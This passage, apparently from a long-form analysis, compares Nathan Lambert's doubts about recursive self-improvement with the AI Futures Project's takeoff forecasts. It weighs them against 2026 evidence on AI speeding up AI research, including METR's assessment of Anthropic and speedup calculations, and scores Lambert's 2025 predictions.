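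In this model, Lambert's complexity brake amounts to a high β, and his doubts about teaching intuition amount to a low M. Lifland's team estimates β from the history of AI progress. For M, it combines surveys of how much researchers differ in taste with evidence on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. The most important number in the dispute, how quickly AIs gain research taste as they become more capable, is still largely a guess. Lifland said that essentially nobody had studied it, at least in public.

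He also described a mistake in the original timelines model that is relevant to the complexity brake. The team had assumed that AI which doubles the speed of research also doubles the rate of software progress, without allowing for improvements becoming harder to find. The new model allows for this, and in it AI speeds up progress less in the years before coding is fully automated. Lifland's median from an automated coder to superintelligence is now two years, with a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten. Part of the extra time comes from measuring from an earlier point, since an automated coder is a weaker milestone than a superhuman one.

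### Lambert's forecasts and lossy self-improvement

Lambert first put dates on his view in October 2025, in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, after a weekend of debating AI timelines at a conference. He expected AI to replace research engineers, who implement scientists' ideas and test them against existing methods, in 3 to 7 years. He expected tools to automate 80–90% of the job within 1 to 3 years, but considered full replacement a high bar because the AI would have to outdo a human engineer who also uses AI. He did not expect AI to fully automate researchers within 5 to 10 years, though he thought it might change science so much that researchers' role mattered far less.

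Lambert's range for engineers runs from late 2028 to late 2032, which includes Lifland's original median of 2030 for a superhuman coder. The milestones aren't identical, but they were no longer far apart on coding. They still differed on research. Lambert thought scientists would be able to test many more ideas but wouldn't come up with many more, and he described science as a social marketplace in which researchers have to convince their colleagues. That is a good reason to expect delays while people run the research, but it matters much less once AIs run it, as in AI 2027.

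Greenblatt, who was at the same conference, summed up Lambert's view over dinner: better engineering tools would roughly offset the growing difficulty of scaling compute, so progress would feel linear. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that this summary left out his complexity brake, which he expected to slow progress further. One reader commented that AI would be good at the infrastructure work that complexity creates, leaving ideas and compute as the bottlenecks.

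Lambert developed the argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. In recursive self-improvement, AIs build better AIs, which are then better at building the next ones. Lambert argued that a takeoff of this kind requires that models keep improving themselves, that each round bring larger gains than the last, and that the process lose no efficiency. He thought that models were becoming central to AI development, but that friction would undermine all three conditions. He called the result lossy self-improvement and expected progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

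The friction he discussed most is that AI can automate only narrow research. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for example, lets agents run their own experiments to lower a model's loss. Lambert expected this to work, but argued that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful, and that the best researchers improve many things at once. He estimated that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. He also recalled that AutoML, which automatically searched for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

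This responds to Greenblatt's idea of training AIs on small experiments by giving a reason the skill might not transfer. The comparison to AutoML is weaker, because AutoML methods couldn't read a failed run and form a new hypothesis, and Lambert agreed that language models would do more. He didn't discuss training AIs to predict experimental results, which would target judgement more directly.

He also expected diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher benefits greatly from three or four, but few people can direct 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks for them every day. The agents are also similar, so they tend to come up with the same solutions. Lambert cited Amdahl's law and concluded that the final bottleneck would be the intuition of the best few researchers, along with time for experiments. But if AIs acquire that intuition, people no longer have to think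 of the tasks. He wrote that the models would soon run into the same limit, but did not explain why that would happen to an AI better than the best researchers. The similarity between copies is a more lasting problem, though Kokotajlo and Lifland already reduce their multipliers to account for it.

The remaining friction is that people decide who gets the chips. Lambert now thought this alone would have only a very minor effect on the pace, although he still doubted that companies would give AIs that much compute. He didn't answer Greenblatt's argument that the research would pay for itself.

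On Interconnects, Lambert granted that AI would automate engineering and then basic research, such as choosing a model's architecture and settings, but he saw no simple way to get from there to new paradigms. Greenblatt's account of reasoning models suggests that the line between basic research and new paradigms is less clear. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that researchers could probably have got interesting results in mathematics by applying RL to GPT-3's reasoning, if they had scaled it up and got the details right. If so, AIs that are very good at details might reach some new paradigms sooner, although Greenblatt also said that plentiful compute helps researchers get past mistakes in the details.

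By September, Lambert had conceded more, accepting in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) that AI would soon make the cycle of designing and testing experiments 10 times faster, but not the work of forming hypotheses and building intuition. Under Amdahl's law, this would make research 1.8 times faster if the cycle takes up half of the work, and 3.6 times faster if it takes up 80%. The second figure is above Greenblatt's 3x for a superhuman coder. Lambert has never specified the share he has in mind, so it's unclear whether he still rejects a multiplier of that size. In October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he also expected models to become superhuman at engineering for large GPU clusters within a few years. He thought this would make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

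Lambert said he would change his mind if AI made foundational breakthroughs of the kind that take imagination, and that he was very unsure whether the leading companies had already seen some in private. He had just listened to a podcast with three researchers, John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. He strongly agreed with their account of what current training methods can and can't do, but their forecasts surprised him. According to a summary he had an AI model make, Schulman expected AI to make researchers 10 times more productive in about two years, while O'Neill expected that to take five to ten years.

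## What the evidence since 2025 shows

When Lambert and Greenblatt argued in 2025, nearly every number they used was a guess. By the end of 2026 there was evidence to check the guesses against, most of it from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI. The evidence covers how much code AI writes, how much of the research it does, and how fast models improve. These can grow at very different rates.

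### More code and faster progress

By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as they had averaged from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. They studied software in general, not AI laboratories, but this is the kind of gap to expect if Lambert is right about bottlenecks.

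Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code is hard to interpret, as a LessWrong discussion started by Kwa, a METR researcher, shows. Suppose research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of people's time. Even if coding took no time, useful output could then only double, because people would spend all their time on the other work. Eight times as much code therefore means either that researchers now use code in place of other kinds of work, or that much of the extra code is worth little.

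Anthropic also used its own models to estimate the share of its research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest went at its old speed, research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times faster. Any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

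It has been hard to measure directly how much AI speeds up developers. When METR (2026) tried to time developers with and without AI, many declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Timings were also unreliable for people running several agents at once. METR thought its estimate of the speedup was probably too low. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

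The most informative study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looks at the models themselves. METR staff spent over eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

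The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4x. This might be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

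METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic gave the evaluators free tokens but didn't pay them, and Bot Mutiny notes that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from the company.

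Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2, and gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's and METR's estimates aren't independent, since both rely on Anthropic's data.

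All this counts against Lambert's prediction of no obvious acceleration, at least at Anthropic. But people could still disagree over whether twice the old pace is "obvious" acceleration, and outsiders see less of it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The forecasters who expected a takeoff were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

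### How much labour it takes to double progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widened this range to 2–3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

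For the research itself, Cotra assumed that labour (L) and experiment compute (C) matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.5 × C^0.5.

With the same compute, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. She raised this estimate to about 10x because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A 10x increase means everyone at the company does everything ten times faster, which is a much larger gain than having ten times as many employees. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12x, although such self-reports are often too high.

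If these figures are roughly accurate, both sides are partly right. Most of the extra labour goes into waiting for experiments and looking for harder ideas, as Lambert predicted. But the remaining 2x to 3x speedup in algorithms is already close to the 3x that Greenblatt expected from a superhuman coder.

Cotra's formula and Amdahl's law give similar speedups at this stage. If AI makes 80% of research 10 times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 3.6x, and Cotra's formula gives 3.2x for a tenfold increase in labour. They differ later on, because Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 5x as long as people do the other 20%, whereas Cotra's formula has no cap and would give AI 2027's 25x with 625 times as much labour. We can't tell from a doubling of overall progress which formula will hold.

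Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much each improvement in the models speeds up the next one. In a July 2026 note for METR, two researchers called the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They listed possible bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the November assessment also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That analysis bears more directly on Lambert's argument than the headline figure does, but Anthropic redacted the details.

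The July note also helps explain why people in this debate misunderstand each other. Some use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from models to their successors, while Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. He can therefore deny that it is happening and still accept a good deal of acceleration.

### Can AI choose what to research?

Lambert expected AI to run quick cycles of trial and error without learning which questions matter. Anthropic ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. It took difficult moments from real research sessions and checked whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

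The article describes this score as how often Claude "matched" the human's judgement, so it is unclear whether 64% is better or worse than the researchers themselves. Claude still improved by 13 points in five months at something Lambert thought would be hard to train. But he was mainly thinking of choices between projects, such as OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3, and choosing the next step in an existing project is a much smaller decision.

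At that larger scale, METR's findings support Lambert's view. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. So far, Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace with people still directing the most important work.

Results in mathematics now clearly show that AI models can make discoveries, so Patel's question about the lack of them, which Lambert had quoted, is out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

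This is weaker evidence about research taste. The analysis ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so mathematicians had already decided they were worth solving. Judging the solutions also takes less taste, because a proof is either right or wrong. In September, twenty-five Fields medallists made the related complaint that AI can now solve major problems, but that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. AI research has fewer famous problems with agreed statements, but it has many measurable goals, such as reaching the same loss with less compute. Progress on those goals alone could speed up AI development a great deal.

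### How far reinforcement learning reaches

Lambert thought RL mostly strengthened skills that models had learned in pretraining, and doubted that it would extend their abilities to very different domains. Since then, RL and the rest of post-training have become much more important. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert says that within 18 months post-training grew from a small final step into the main way leading companies improve their models. He still counts the scaling laws of RL among the field's neglected questions, so researchers know less about how much additional RL will improve models than about how much additional pretraining will.

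Kokotajlo also expected RL to run into limits. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he suggested that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up RL, and that they couldn't keep up that pace once RL took up most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Instead, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress sped up again.

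That is evidence against an early plateau, but we can't infer much from it about transfer. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, the kind RL works best on, and its evaluators were unsure how well the result carried over to broader abilities. Several of Anthropic's benchmarks were also nearly saturated. A model could do very well on all of them and still struggle to control a robot or judge an unfinished research idea, though only the second would matter for a software-only explosion.

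### Where the compute goes

Lambert had proposed judging companies' expectations by whether they moved compute from customers to research. By October 2026 he was saying that the leading laboratories focus mainly on internal uses of their models, such as automating AI research. That focus is consistent with the companies expecting returns from automating research, but it does not show that they have given research a larger share of their chips.

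METR's assessment was meant to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped it halfway through. A completed assessment might have helped, but it would not have covered the split between research and serving customers.

The evidence is better on Lambert's claim that progress simply follows compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used.

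This makes faster algorithmic progress more valuable. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress instead of half, improving them 10 times as fast makes overall progress 7 times as fast rather than 5.5 times. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better algorithms still takes experiments, so Kaplan's account weakens Lambert's argument about training runs but not the one about scarce research compute.

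### The forecasts move out and back

The AI Futures Project first moved towards the sceptics. In December 2025, its new model used Lifland's estimates to forecast a superhuman coder in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the older model. Where the comparison gives a five-year difference, about two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, and another came from counting experiment compute as an input. Lifland set his own forecast later than the model's, partly because the model left out data bottlenecks, which Lambert had emphasised from the start.

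An explosion was also less likely in the new model. In its median case, if progress came only from better research taste, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and only 17% were at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an automated coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly. They also began to rely more on how much AI speeds up coding, because it was unclear how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace engineers.

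The largest change followed METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

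| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Lambert | AI replaces research engineers | Late 2028 to late 2032 |
| October 2025 | Lambert | AI fully automates researchers | Not within 5–10 years |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
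| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their older model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, and the last uses only runs that were very unlikely under the model.

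They also calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of AI 2027. A simpler conversion puts the real world roughly on the scenario's schedule. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall speedup of 1.7x implies a progress multiplier of about 2.4x, which OpenBrain reaches around the end of 2026. Either result is striking because the scenario's authors had mostly expected events to take longer.

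Lambert's view changed less. In October 2026 he predicted "a massive acceleration over a few years" as engineering became less of a bottleneck, but preferred to call it "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling". In software, he expected good ideas to become much more valuable than good execution. His remaining disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore mostly about who will have the ideas. A month earlier, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), he had said that both he and Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, were very uncertain about where AI was heading.

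### Scoring the 2025 predictions

Lambert's prediction about reliability has held up well. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. The Next Web reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. AI 2027 implied the same thing about reliability, so this evidence doesn't favour Lambert over the scenario.

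| Prediction from April 2025 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No obvious acceleration | Probably wrong at Anthropic, where progress has roughly doubled in pace |
| AI helps with research, with no autonomous takeoff | Right so far |
| Many unreliable tasks become about 95% reliable | On course |
| AI far surpasses people at coding, under much the same constraints | On course for coding; research is already faster, but people still direct the most important parts |
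| RL brings better agents, but no general action-taking model | Undecided |
| Research gets a shrinking share of compute | Undecided, though Lambert's own later remark points the other way |
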